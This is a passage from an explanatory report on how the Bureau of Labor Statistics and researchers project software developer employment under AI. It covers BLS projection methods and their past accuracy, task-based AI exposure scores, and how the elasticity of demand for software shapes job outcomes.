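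The last step divides each industry's jobs among occupations. BLS analysts take each occupation's current share from an employer survey and estimate whether and by how much it will change. They read articles, interview experts and consider factors such as whether firms will outsource the work, workers will become more productive, or a machine or another occupation will take over. The shares in an industry must add up to 100 percent, so raising one lowers others.

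A small change in developers' assumed share of an industry's jobs can greatly change their projected growth. In its 2024–34 projections, BLS expects computer systems design firms to grow from about 2.45 million jobs to 2.83 million, or 15.8 percent. About 29 percent of the country's developers work in these firms, where they hold roughly a fifth of the jobs. If that share holds, the number of developers there rises from 490,000 to 567,000, also 15.8 percent. If an analyst assumes AI will cut the share to 18 percent, the number rises only to 510,000, or 4.2 percent.

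*Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, a BLS fact sheet from August 2026, explains that BLS calls the result a projection and not a forecast because it depends on assumptions. BLS assumes that technology and productivity will advance about as fast as they have in the past. It also assumes full employment in the target year, so it does not try to predict when the next recession will come. Since the method ties the number of jobs to the number of workers, BLS never projects an overall shortage or surplus of labour. If AI were about to put millions of people out of work, a BLS projection could not show it, because the method assumes they would all find jobs in other occupations.

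This is a reasonable way to study long-run change, but a student choosing a degree will have to work in whatever economy they graduate into. BLS knows that people use the figures to plan careers, but it publishes a single number for each occupation, with no range.

### Two decades of projections for programmers

*Occupational employment projections to 2010* (Hecker, 2001) presented BLS's projections for nearly 700 occupations. BLS expected "computer software engineers, applications", who design programs for users, to be the fastest-growing occupation, doubling from 380,000 in 2000 to 760,100 in 2010. Hecker cited rapid advances in computing and demand for new applications, including ones for the internet. BLS expected the number of programmers to grow by 16 percent, about as fast as all jobs.

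| Occupation and decade | Count at start | Projected count at end | Later count | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications software engineers, 2000–10 | 380,000 | 760,100 (+100%) | 520,800 in 2010 (+37%) | BLS had renamed the category "software developers, applications" by 2010 |
| Computer programmers, 2000–10 | 585,000 | 680,000 (+16%) | 363,100 in 2010 (−38%) | Same title, but BLS revised its classification in 2010 |
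| Computer programmers, 2010–20 | 363,100 | 406,800 (+12%) | 121,200 in 2024 (−67%) | The count is four years late, and BLS revised the classification again in 2018 |

Applications development was still a good field to enter in 2000, since employment rose 37 percent in a bad decade. The projection for programmers was less accurate. BLS got the direction of change wrong and overestimated employment by 317,000 jobs, compared with 239,000 for applications engineers.

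The economy explains part of the gap between projected and actual jobs. The base year, 2000, was the top of the dot-com boom, and 2010 came just after a deep recession. Hecker projected 167.8 million total jobs for 2010, but BLS's later figures show 141.9 million. Applications developers held 0.37 percent of those jobs. The same share of 167.8 million would have been about 616,000 developers, so the overall shortage of jobs explains roughly 95,000 of the 239,000 shortfall in developers, and BLS's overestimate of the occupation's share explains the rest. The same calculation for programmers gives 429,000 against a projected 680,000, and the economy explains only about a fifth of that miss. These figures slightly overstate the economy's role, because BLS stopped counting people's second jobs in 2008, which makes the economy look weaker than it was.

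A naive model that assumes each occupation keeps its share of all jobs would have projected 674,000 programmers, almost the same as BLS's 680,000. After all six steps, BLS had in effect assumed no change in programmers' share, which then fell by more than a third. For applications engineers, the naive model would have projected 438,000 jobs, which was 83,000 too low, while BLS was 239,000 too high. But BLS was slightly closer on share of all jobs, the measure it uses to evaluate itself, with an overestimate of 0.09 percentage points against the naive model's underestimate of 0.11.

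The 2010–20 projection is harder to excuse, because BLS projected a 12 percent rise just after the occupation had lost 38 percent of its jobs. The projection was probably high partly because it assumed full employment by 2020. The economy was still far below that level in 2010, and assuming a complete recovery raises the projections for nearly every occupation. If employment fell at a constant percentage rate from 363,100 in 2010 to the 121,200 that BLS counted in 2024, it would have been roughly 170,000 in 2020, well under half the projected number.

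### When the categories change

Some of these losses may only reflect new job titles. If a firm retitles its 20 programmers as software developers, BLS will eventually count 20 fewer programmers and 20 more developers, although their work has not changed. Statisticians also redraw the categories. The projections Hecker described used a new classification with nearly 700 occupations instead of just over 500, and some computing jobs, such as network administrator, got their own category for the first time. Hecker warned that the new groups could not be compared with the old ones.

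Adding programmers and applications engineers together removes the effect of any relabelling between the two occupations. There were 965,000 of these workers in 2000, and BLS projected 1.44 million for 2010, growth of about 50 percent. It then counted 884,000, a fall of 8 percent. Some programmers may have become systems software engineers, who work on things like operating systems and whom BLS counted separately, so the true change was probably a little better, but it was still far below the projection.

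Changing categories also make it hard for BLS to check its own projections, so it left occupations out of its evaluations of the projections to 2006, 2008 and 2010. According to BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*, it then skipped the 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data. As a result, neither decade in the table has an official score.

BLS has handled changes in occupation categories differently from one evaluation to the next. In the 2008–18 evaluation, it could not compare 81 of 840 occupations. For 2012–22, it kept only the occupations whose codes matched exactly. This probably dropped many of the occupations that technology changes most, since statisticians split or merge categories when the work has changed. For 2014–24, BLS kept every occupation by mapping the old categories onto the new ones, sometimes splitting an old count according to past ratios.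 That seems the better method, though the mapped figures are partly estimates.

### How BLS scores itself

The latest evaluation, BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, covers 2014 to 2024. The table compares its figures with those BLS gave for 2008 to 2018.

| Measure | 2008–18 | 2014–24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average growth of occupations, projected | 10.1% | 6.5% |
| Average growth of occupations, actual | 6.7% | 12.9% |
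| Direction right | 78% of occupations | 86% of occupational groups |
| Summed error in job shares, detailed occupations: BLS / naive model | 14.7 / 15.8 | 19.6 / 21.1 |
| Error in job share, computer and mathematical group: BLS / naive model | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.45 / 0.62 |

BLS overestimated total job growth in the first period and underestimated it in the second, the decade to 2024, when the economy gained 19.2 million jobs against a projected 9.8 million. It attributed the first error to the unusually slow recovery from the 2007–09 recession, and the second to the long expansion that followed and the rebound from the pandemic. The economist Dean Baker also cites high immigration after the pandemic.

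Most occupations grow in most decades, so 86 percent accuracy on direction is less impressive than it sounds. Employment rose in 18 of the 22 major groups between 2014 and 2024, so predicting growth for every group would have been right for 82 percent of them. BLS had more trouble projecting which occupations would do better than others. For 2008–18, it correctly projected which ones would grow faster than the economy 52 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

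To calculate the summed error, BLS takes the gap between each occupation's projected and actual share of all jobs, in percentage points, and adds up the gaps without regard to sign. A job projected in the wrong occupation counts twice, once as a surplus and once as a shortfall, so half the sum is the share of jobs in the wrong occupation. In 2024 that share was 9.8 percent for BLS and about 10.6 percent for the naive model, or about 16.7 million and 17.9 million of the economy's 170 million jobs.

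BLS's modelling and research removed about 7 percent of the error of a naive model that assumes the job mix won't change, as it also did for 2008–18. BLS came closer than the naive model in 475 detailed occupations, and the naive model came closer in 345. The job mix changes slowly, so the naive model is hard to beat, though BLS does beat it fairly consistently. But a student who knows only that BLS projects fast growth for an occupation has learned rather little beyond its present size.

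BLS did better for computing, with an error of 0.45 percentage points against the naive model's 0.62. The naive model's error equals the rise in the computer and mathematical group's share of jobs over the decade. BLS must therefore have projected a rise of either 0.17 or 1.07 points, and almost certainly 0.17, since the larger rise would have required the group to grow by about half in ten years. This means BLS projected roughly a quarter of the actual gain. Part of the shortfall came from its industry projections. It projected 21.0 million jobs in 2024 for professional and business services, the sector that includes computer systems design, and the actual number was 22.6 million.

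Independent checks give similar results. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) compared BLS's projections with the actual change in each occupation's share of the workforce. The projections explained 16.3 percent of the variation in the 2000s and 25.6 percent between 2010 and 2019 (correlations of about 0.4 and 0.5). Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, considers this a good performance, despite some large errors. For example, BLS expected the number of telemarketers to grow by 7 percent in the 2010s, but it fell by almost half. Adding an academic index of how easily each occupation could be automated raised the variation explained to about a third, so BLS had left out some useful information.

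A forecast can score well on Atalay's measure by putting occupations in roughly the right order, even if every projected change is too small. BLS's usual mistake appears to be projecting too little change. According to the abstract of *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2024), BLS frequently gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. It had the most trouble with changes in technology. For example, it projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 percent, but the number grew by 553 percent.

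Some of the 553 percent growth in data scientists must be people who already did this work under another title, because the official classification had no separate code for data scientists until its 2018 revision. BLS counted 245,900 of them in 2024, and growth of 553 percent to about that level implies a start below 40,000, in some neighbouring category. Even if half of the growth were relabelling, the BLS projection would have been too low by a factor of about twelve. Heppner also recommends that BLS put ranges around its projections. Ranges make sense in a case like this because a new kind of job can grow from almost nothing and doesn't appear in past staffing patterns.

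### The falling projection for developers

For software developers and testers together, BLS projected growth of 25 percent for 2021–31 and again for 2022–32. It then cut the figure to 17 percent for 2023–33, to 15 percent for 2024–34 and, in projections published on 27 August 2026, to 10 percent for 2025–35. The same release slightly raised projected growth for all jobs, from 3.1 to 3.5 percent, so a gloomier view of the whole economy does not explain the latest cut. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects 7.3 percent growth for the computer and mathematical group by 2035, down from 10.1 percent in the previous year's projections. For programmers, by contrast, BLS had already projected a decline of about 6 percent for 2024–34.

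The change is larger than it looks from the percentages, because growth since 2023 has been slow. BLS's 2023–33 projections put the number of developers (excluding testers) at 1,995,700 in 2033. It now projects 1,892,600 in 2035, which is 103,000 fewer despite the later date. Steady growth toward the older figure would have added about 61,000 developers between 2023 and 2025, but BLS counted an increase of only 26,000.

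The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives only reasons for growth on its page about the occupation. It expects firms to need developers for AI, robotics and internet-connected devices, for products that contain more and more software, such as electric vehicles, and for protection against security threats. It does not estimate there how much of the cut in its projection from 15 to 10 percent comes from AI tools that write code.

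*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) explains how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) accounted for AI in its 2023–33 projections, using information available in June 2024. BLS accepted that AI was well suited to software developers' tasks, but argued that higher productivity could make software cheaper and so increase demand for it, and that firms would need developers to build and maintain AI systems. It saw "no clear evidence" that productivity gains would outweigh demand, and projected that the number of developers would rise by 17.9 percent.

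BLS's general rule is to change its projections for a new technology only when its research gives a clear expectation of the effect on jobs. It cites two precedents. In the early 2000s digital cameras were already replacing film, so BLS lowered its projection for photographic process workers before the job losses showed up in its data. In the 2010s many people expected self-driving trucks, but BLS judged the timing too uncertain and did not adjust its projection. The number of heavy-truck drivers then rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

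BLS was right not to lower its projection for truck drivers, but its projection for photographic work was less accurate than BLS suggests. It projected a decline of 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014, and the occupation shrank by 67 percent, from 86,300 jobs to 28,800. BLS chose this case as an example of good judgment, and the technology was familiar and its effect clear, yet the projected loss was about a third of the actual one. That error is close to Heppner's factor of two to three.

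BLS has projected job losses from AI in other occupations. It expects the number of insurance claims adjusters to fall by 5.1 percent between 2024 and 2034, because AI can estimate the cost of damage from photographs, and the number of medical transcriptionists to fall by 4.9 percent, because software can turn speech into text. In both jobs a single tool does much of the core work, and BLS sees little reason for demand to rise in response. In computing, BLS has mostly treated AI as a source of new jobs. As late as July 2026, *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) attributed strong expected growth in the computer and mathematical group to the adoption of AI, and projected growth of 33.5 percent for data scientists. BLS published the lower projections for the group six weeks later.

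BLS is more cautious in its August fact sheet. It now lists the computer and mathematical group first among those where its AI-related changes are concentrated, and acknowledges that technology could advance faster than it has in the past. With the new projections, it also began publishing categories that rank occupations by AI exposure. But it still assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and adjusts its projections conservatively, where it finds convincing evidence.

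BLS has good grounds for assuming that AI will spread gradually. It says that technology has usually displaced workers more slowly than technologists expect, and the forecasters in METR's trial made the technologists' mistake when they greatly overestimated how much AI would help experienced developers. But METR's later estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate directly contradicts BLS's assumption, and BLS says its methods are not designed for rapid change. The 10 percent projection is best read as an estimate of developer employment in 2035 if AI spreads through firms at the speed of earlier technologies.

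Past errors can supply the missing range. BLS was off by 0.45 percentage points for the computer and mathematical group in 2014–24 and by 0.51 in 2008–18. An error of 0.45 points in 2035 would be about 790,000 jobs. Developers make up nearly a third of the group, so their share of the error would be about 250,000 jobs, more than the 174,700 that BLS projects they will gain. The number of developers in 2035 could then be anywhere from roughly 1.64 million to 2.14 million, a 4 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. This range is probably too narrow, because errors for single occupations partly cancel out within a group and because it leaves out booms and recessions. The errors also come from two decades in which programmers did not yet have coding agents.

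## Can researchers tell in advance which tasks AI will take over?

BLS projects jobs mainly from past trends, which cannot show the effect of a new tool, so some researchers judge whether AI could do or speed up each task in an occupation and combine the answers into an exposure score. Scores made in early 2023 correctly identified programming as work that language models would change a great deal, but they have been much less useful for predicting how many programmers would have jobs.

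### Frey and Osborne's estimates

The best-known attempt from before language models is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They started with 70 occupations labelled as automatable or not. A statistical model learned which job characteristics in the O*NET database went with each label, then gave every occupation a probability. They classed about 47 percent of US employment as high-risk, meaning that computers could do the work "perhaps over the next decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear.

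"The Future of Employment" (2013) put the probability of automation at 0.48 for computer programmers, 0.13 for developers of systems software and 0.042 for developers of applications. The ranking was right, since the official count of programmers fell by two thirds between 2010 and 2024 while the number of developers rose. But much of that fall came before AI could write useful code, and some of it was only a change in how jobs were labelled, so the correct ranking is weak evidence that the method works.

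Frey and Osborne's written predictions about software have held up better than their estimated probabilities. They wrote that even the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", and they expected algorithms that would "learn how to write programs to satisfy specifications provided by a human". That is a fair description of a coding agent, yet their model gave application developers a 4 percent chance of automation. The model treated creative and social intelligence as the main protection against automation, so it gave writers 3.8 percent and mathematicians 4.7 percent, compared with 72 percent for carpenters. A decade later, raters considering language models put writers and mathematicians among the occupations most exposed to AI.

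### How to build a score from tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper written mostly at OpenAI and published in a journal in 2024, asked a narrower question. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, covering 1,016 occupations, and had GPT-4 rate every one. People rated only some of the tasks, along with 2,087 more general work activities that O*NET links to tasks, and Eloundou and colleagues combined these ratings into human scores for the tasks. The raters had to decide whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for the task, with no loss of quality. They used three labels:

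- A task is not exposed if the model would save little time or make the result worse.
- It is directly exposed if the model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, would halve the time.
- It is exposed with added software if the model alone would not be enough, but somebody could build a tool on top of it that would.

Eloundou and colleagues scored each occupation by counting a directly exposed task as 1, a task that needs added software as 0.5, and any other task as 0, then taking the average. If a job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which four are directly exposed, four need added software and two are not exposed, its score is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.6. This does not mean that AI will do 60 percent of the job, or that the job has a 60 percent chance of disappearing.

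O*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues usually gave core tasks double weight. If the two unexposed tasks in the example are supplemental and the rest are core, the score rises to 12/18, or 0.67. The half credit for added software affects the score far more than these weights do, since the example job would score 0.4 with no credit and 0.8 with full credit.

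Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, calculated how the national figures change with the credit given to tools that nobody has built yet. With no credit, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The number rises to 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They call the weight "a choice that no data can settle", because it depends on how much an unbuilt tool should count today.

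The labels are also less reliable than they look. People and GPT-4 agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. But each put only about one task in seven in that group, so two raters who picked that many tasks at random would agree 75 percent of the time. They agreed more closely on whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out. Eloundou and colleagues did the human ratings themselves, along with contractors who had reviewed model output for OpenAI. These raters knew language models well but, as the researchers acknowledge, did not know most of the jobs.

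Of the skills that Eloundou and colleagues tested, programming had the strongest link with exposure to AI, and this result has held up. With the other skills held equal, an occupation where programming matters most scored about 0.62 higher for exposure in the human ratings than one where it matters least. Critical thinking and science were linked to lower exposure.

### Counting what people use AI for

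A newer kind of measure counts what people already do with AI. The Anthropic Economic Index, first published in February 2025, uses a Claude model with privacy safeguards to match each user conversation to the O*NET task it most resembles. The index also sorts use into automation and "augmentation", in which AI complements the user's work.

*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) found that using AI to complement work is associated with higher wages, while using it to automate work is associated with lower wages. Well-paid jobs may contain more tasks that people want to keep control of, so this doesn't necessarily mean that automation lowers pay.

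Anthropic has also used the data to score each occupation's "observed exposure". According to Mouchel and colleagues, a task counts only if it has at least 100 recorded uses and the 2023 labels rated it as exposed, directly or with added software. Each task that counts gets between 0.5 and 1, with more for automation use. In the ten-task job, suppose that people often use Claude for four of the eight exposed tasks, handing over two completely and working through the other two with it. If all ten tasks take equal time, the observed score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.3, half the theoretical score.

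The two tasks that raters called unexposed in 2023 score zero even if thousands of people now use Claude for them, so the measure of use partly depends on the theory it seems to test. For this reason, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) rejects such hybrid scores as independent evidence of adoption.

Raw usage gives a fairer test of the 2023 labels. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, tasks rated directly exposed account for 68 percent of Claude use and tasks rated unexposed for 3 percent, although GPT-4 had put only 13.5 percent of tasks in the first group and about 45 percent in the second. The labels were good at identifying tasks that would see little Claude use, but much worse at predicting which exposed tasks people would use it for. When Mouchel and colleagues tested whether the labels could separate exposed tasks with recorded Claude use from exposed tasks without it, the labels scored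 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both results can be true if a few heavily used tasks, many of them in programming, make up most of the 68 percent.

Usage data come from companies that sell the models. Anthropic publishes figures for Claude, and Microsoft researchers analysed nine months of US Copilot use in *Working with AI* (2025). Commercial interest could bias the numbers either way, since a seller wants its product to look powerful but may not want it to look like a replacement for staff. Outsiders can't read the conversations to check how the company's model sorted them.

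A bigger known problem is that each company has data only on its own customers. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto report that tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up more than a third of Claude queries, though those occupations account for 3.4 percent of US jobs. In a separate study of ChatGPT, only 4.2 percent of prompts concerned programming. Crane and Soto also note that the first Claude data left out business customers, and that many Copilot queries may just be web searches.

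*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares the two largest sources. Scores based on Claude range from 5 to 62 percent across occupations, while those based on ChatGPT range from 27 to 40 percent. Part of the difference arises because the Claude scores average over 17,659 detailed tasks and the ChatGPT scores over only 41 broad activities, and averaging over broad activities makes occupations look more alike.

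### The official categories of August 2026

BLS published a classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), with the 2025–35 projections. According to TechInformed, BLS combined five outside sources, three that estimate what AI could do and two that record what people do with Claude and Copilot. It then sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure relative to one another. A relative ranking avoids the argument over half credit, but it cannot show whether overall exposure is rising.

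The very high group has 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives. BLS projects that the number of web developers will grow by nearly 4 percent by 2035, while the number of customer service representatives will fall by 5 percent. BLS says the categories do not separate automation from complementary use and should not be read as forecasts of employment, wages or worker replacement.

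### Do the measures agree about software jobs?

Measures built since 2023 agree that software work is near the top.

| Measure | What the number means | Software jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Probability that computers could take over the occupation | Programmers 0.48, application developers 0.042 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023, GPT-4 ratings | Share of tasks that AI could speed up, with half credit for added software | Blockchain engineers 0.97 |
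| Anthropic, observed exposure | Share of tasks that people use Claude for, with more credit for automation use | Programmers about 0.75 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, August 2026 | Rank relative to other occupations | Web developers "very high" |

The 0.75 figure comes from *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*, an unofficial chart of Anthropic's data. Programmers rank first of the 756 occupations in the chart, and the average is 0.08. Crane and Soto compared the Eloundou scores with the Claude data and found notable disagreement across occupations, but coders are among the most exposed in both.

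Despite this agreement, software developers, who outnumber programmers by more than ten to one, are hard to score. O*NET's task list describes them as designing software and meeting clients, and only occasionally writing code. When Crane and Soto used that list to estimate how important programming was to developers, they got a fairly low figure. They judged it wrong, checked it against what developers say they do, and counted developers as coders anyway. Any score that averages over O*NET's list has the same error. The right weight for coding is hard to know, because studies of developers' time put it at anywhere from 11 to more than 60 percent of the week.

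Outside software, the choice of rater can greatly change the estimate. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the 2023 rubric using three newer models, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the range as 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. One model rated 3 percent of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51 percent that way.

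Other evidence suggests that ratings can be more stable. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three 2026 models scored about 18,000 tasks with a different rubric, and their average scores per occupation were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 on a 100-point scale. Perhaps much of the instability elsewhere comes from asking whether somebody could build helpful software, a vague question that leaves a lot to the rater's imagination. Models that agree may still share the same errors, though, because they learned from much of the same text.

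### How quickly scores go out of date

The 2023 human ratings applied to the GPT-3.5 models then available in ChatGPT, which could write code but could not open a project's files or run its tests. A tool that could do those things counted as added software, and developers now have such tools in the form of coding agents. If the added software needed for all four half-credit tasks in the ten-task job is now available, the job's score should be 0.8 instead of 0.6, before counting any newly exposed tasks.

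For programming, the scores have a different fault, which updating cannot fix. They are capped at 1, and GPT-4 already rated blockchain engineers at 0.97 in 2023. A tool that halves the time for a task and an agent that finishes it alone both count as 1, so the scores could never reflect the change from suggesting a function to completing a day's work, the change a student choosing a career most needs to know about.

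Nobody can yet say how much the average score has risen since 2023, because changing the method affects it more than the passage of time seems to. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models rate every O*NET task, assuming the worker has a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use office software. The average was 0.47, compared with 0.35 under the 2023 labels. It fell to 0.31 when the models also had to break each task into steps, read recent news and research, and consider working conditions. In the final version of the index, court reporters dropped from 0.96 to 0.21, while market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89.

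Usage data also become outdated. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares the official growth projections for 2024–34 with each occupation's share of Claude conversations. In the December 2024 data, occupations that used Claude more had somewhat better projections, though the link could have been chance. By February 2026, occupations that used it more had clearly worse projections. Both comparisons used the same projections, so the difference came from changes in who used Claude and for what over those fourteen months.

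Researchers still use the old labels. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, published in November 2026, takes GPT-4's 2023 ratings as its main measure. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI company Cohere's research lab, found that work aimed at policymakers mostly kept to the 2023 scores while the improved methods circulated among specialists. Mouchel and colleagues have set up their index so that new dated versions can be released, which would at least let people compare like with like.

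### Have the scores predicted what happened to jobs?

A fair test needs a score that existed before the jobs changed. The closest thing to a successful forecast is in programming. Crane and Soto found that employment of coders has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percent a year more slowly than before, after allowing for how fast the industries that employ them grew. Eloundou and colleagues had singled out programming in early 2023, before most of this slowdown. AI may not explain all of it, because the adjustment for industry growth would not account for anything that affected coders in all industries at once, such as overhiring during the pandemic.

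Results across the whole economy are mixed. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the US think tank EIG, tried five exposure measures and found no sign that AI had raised unemployment among the most exposed workers. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) found that vacancies in exposed occupations in the second quarter of 2025 were about 5.5 percent below what the earlier pattern implied. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), which used US data to 2026, found that job-finding and job-switching rates fell more for highly exposed workers than for others.

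These findings are compatible if firms have mostly slowed hiring and kept their existing staff. That would hurt people looking for a first job most, and *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026) does report weaker employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, though this finding is descriptive and doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

BLS had flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that they lost 0.2 percent of those jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. If they had grown at the overall rate, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. BLS was right about the direction, but some of these occupations may have been shrinking anyway. For example, BLS attributes the expected losses among telephone operators to automated phone systems, and not simply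 to AI.

Stronger claims for the scores mostly come from fitting them to past data. Lund and colleagues describe work by Frank and others showing that no single score predicts unemployment risk well, and that several scores move in opposite directions. A weighted combination of five explained 29.8 percent of the differences between occupations, but the weights favoured the most informative scores, which a forecaster would have to identify beforehand. Such fits can also be fragile. When Yin and colleagues changed only the model that rated the tasks, the estimated effect of exposure on county employment went from a significant fall to an insignificant rise.

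Better labels would not fully solve this, because a score counts a job's exposed tasks but doesn't show which ones they are. Two jobs could both score 0.6 and have opposite prospects. Lund and colleagues summarise a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job advertisements in 39 countries, which separated automation of a job's easier tasks from automation of its expert tasks. Only the second kind predicted stagnant wages and job losses.

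The order of tasks matters too. In a model by Demirer and colleagues, also described by Lund and colleagues, AI takes over unbroken runs of steps. At the clinic, an agent can write the reminder feature, test it and fix what fails, all unattended. If a person had to approve each step, the tasks would be just as exposed to AI, but the developer would have to stay available throughout.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, its analysts used published scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to study. They then looked for reasons why employers might want more or fewer of those workers. For computer occupations, they found reasons for both. For example, AI lets people in other jobs do some of the programming, but insecure AI-written code may create work for testers and security analysts.

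## Why is demand for programmers hard to predict even when the tools are known?

Even if the BLS analysts had known exactly what coding agents will be able to do in 2036, they could not have determined from that alone whether AI will create more computing jobs than it removes. They would still have had to estimate how much more software people will buy once it gets cheaper, who will build it, and how many of today's students will have trained as developers by then.

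### From cheaper software to jobs

The simplest model assumes that the price of software equals its labour cost and that developers' wages stay fixed. If new tools multiply output per developer by *A*, each program needs 1/*A* as much labour, so its price falls to 1/*A* of what it was. If the elasticity of demand is *e* at every price, customers buy *A*ᵉ times as much software. Each developer produces *A* times as much, so the number of jobs is multiplied by *A*ᵉ/*A*, or *A*ᵉ⁻¹.

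If the tools double output per developer, the price of software halves. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much software, and firms need 41 percent more developers. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy only 1.41 times as much, and firms need 29 percent fewer. At an elasticity of 1, the number of jobs stays the same.

Coding tools don't speed up everything a developer does. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of a developer's time and becomes twice as fast. The same work now takes 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the original time, so output per developer rises by about 18 percent.

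| What the tools do | Output per developer | Jobs if *e* = 1.5 | Jobs if *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make all the work twice as fast | 2.00 times | +41% | −29% |
| Make writing code (30% of the work) twice as fast | 1.18 times | +8% | −8% |
| Cut the time for writing code to zero | 1.43 times | +20% | −16% |

The gap between the last two columns grows from 16 percentage points to 70 as the tools do more of the work. Guessing the wrong elasticity in 2023 would have caused a small error in a jobs forecast, but the same wrong guess about the tools of 2036 could cause a very large one.

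The forecast also depends on the model's assumptions. Much of the price of commercial software covers sales, support, servers and profit. If developers' pay is 40 percent of the price, doubling their output cuts the price by only 20 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 40 percent more software. Each unit needs half as many developers, so jobs fall by 30 percent. Jobs would grow only if the elasticity were above 3.1. A company that builds tools for its own staff is closer to the first model, because most of its spending on them is for developers' time.

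Wages also change. Suppose a 1 percent rise in pay draws 1 percent more people into the occupation. If output per programmer doubles and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, jobs and pay both rise by about 15 percent, whereas jobs would rise by 41 percent if pay stayed fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, jobs and pay both fall by about 21 percent. (In general, if a 1 percent rise in pay draws in *n* percent more people, the exponent *e* − 1 becomes (*e* − 1)*n*/(*n* + *e*).) The number of jobs may therefore look stable during a large change in demand because part of the effect is on pay.

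### How elastic is demand for software?

According to a summary of an April podcast, *Alex Imas on Why Economists Might Be Getting AI Wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Imas considers the elasticity of consumer demand the key variable in whether AI causes mass unemployment, but economists don't have enough data on it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) explains that cheaper development can make it worthwhile to build applications that nobody would have paid for before, but concludes that whether this will expand total demand disproportionately is an empirical question.

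James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, has the closest thing to an estimate of how demand responds to productivity. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), he divided the inflation-adjusted output of US software by the number of developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, so firms needed more developers. Bessen counts 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. He concludes that demand is elastic enough for productivity gains to add jobs, as they have for decades, and sees little reason to expect a different result from a further gain of 50 percent.

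Bessen gives no elasticity, but the figures are enough for a rough estimate. Output per developer rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025, or about 4.2 percent a year. If prices fell at that rate and caused all the growth in output, the elasticity was a little over 2. But people would have bought more software even at unchanged prices, because they got smartphones, faster internet connections and higher incomes. If those causes account for half the growth in output, the elasticity was about 1.1. If they account for two thirds, it was about 0.7, which means better tools reduced the number of developers while other causes increased it by more.

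Which of these is right hardly mattered while productivity rose slowly, but it matters a lot if productivity jumps. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and demand grows by 7 percent a year for other reasons, which also fits Bessen's figures. A 50 percent gain in productivity spread over ten years would leave about 60 percent more developers, because demand would have ten years to grow. If the same gain came in two years, there would be about 6 percent fewer developers. Twenty years of growing employment are therefore weaker evidence about the next few years than Bessen suggests.

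Recent growth is also uncertain. BLS's count of developers is far lower than Bessen's and hardly grew between 2023 and 2025, so the two presumably define the occupation differently.

Studies of single firms can't easily show how cheaper software changes total demand for programmers, because a firm that makes software more cheaply can take customers from its rivals and hire more people while the market as a whole hires fewer. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, raise this problem about their own estimates of how GitHub Copilot changed hiring at large firms.

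### When buyers have enough

The elasticity can also change as prices fall. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. Machines greatly reduced the labour needed to make cloth in the 19th century, yet the number of textile workers grew for over a hundred years because cheaper cloth found so many new buyers and uses. By the mid-20th century people had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer made them buy much more, so employment fell as productivity kept rising. Steel and cars followed the same pattern.

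This can happen with no change in people's tastes. In a made-up example, a thousand clinics would each like a booking system, and the amount they would pay varies around $20,000. Developers cost $100,000 a year, and the price of a system equals its labour cost.

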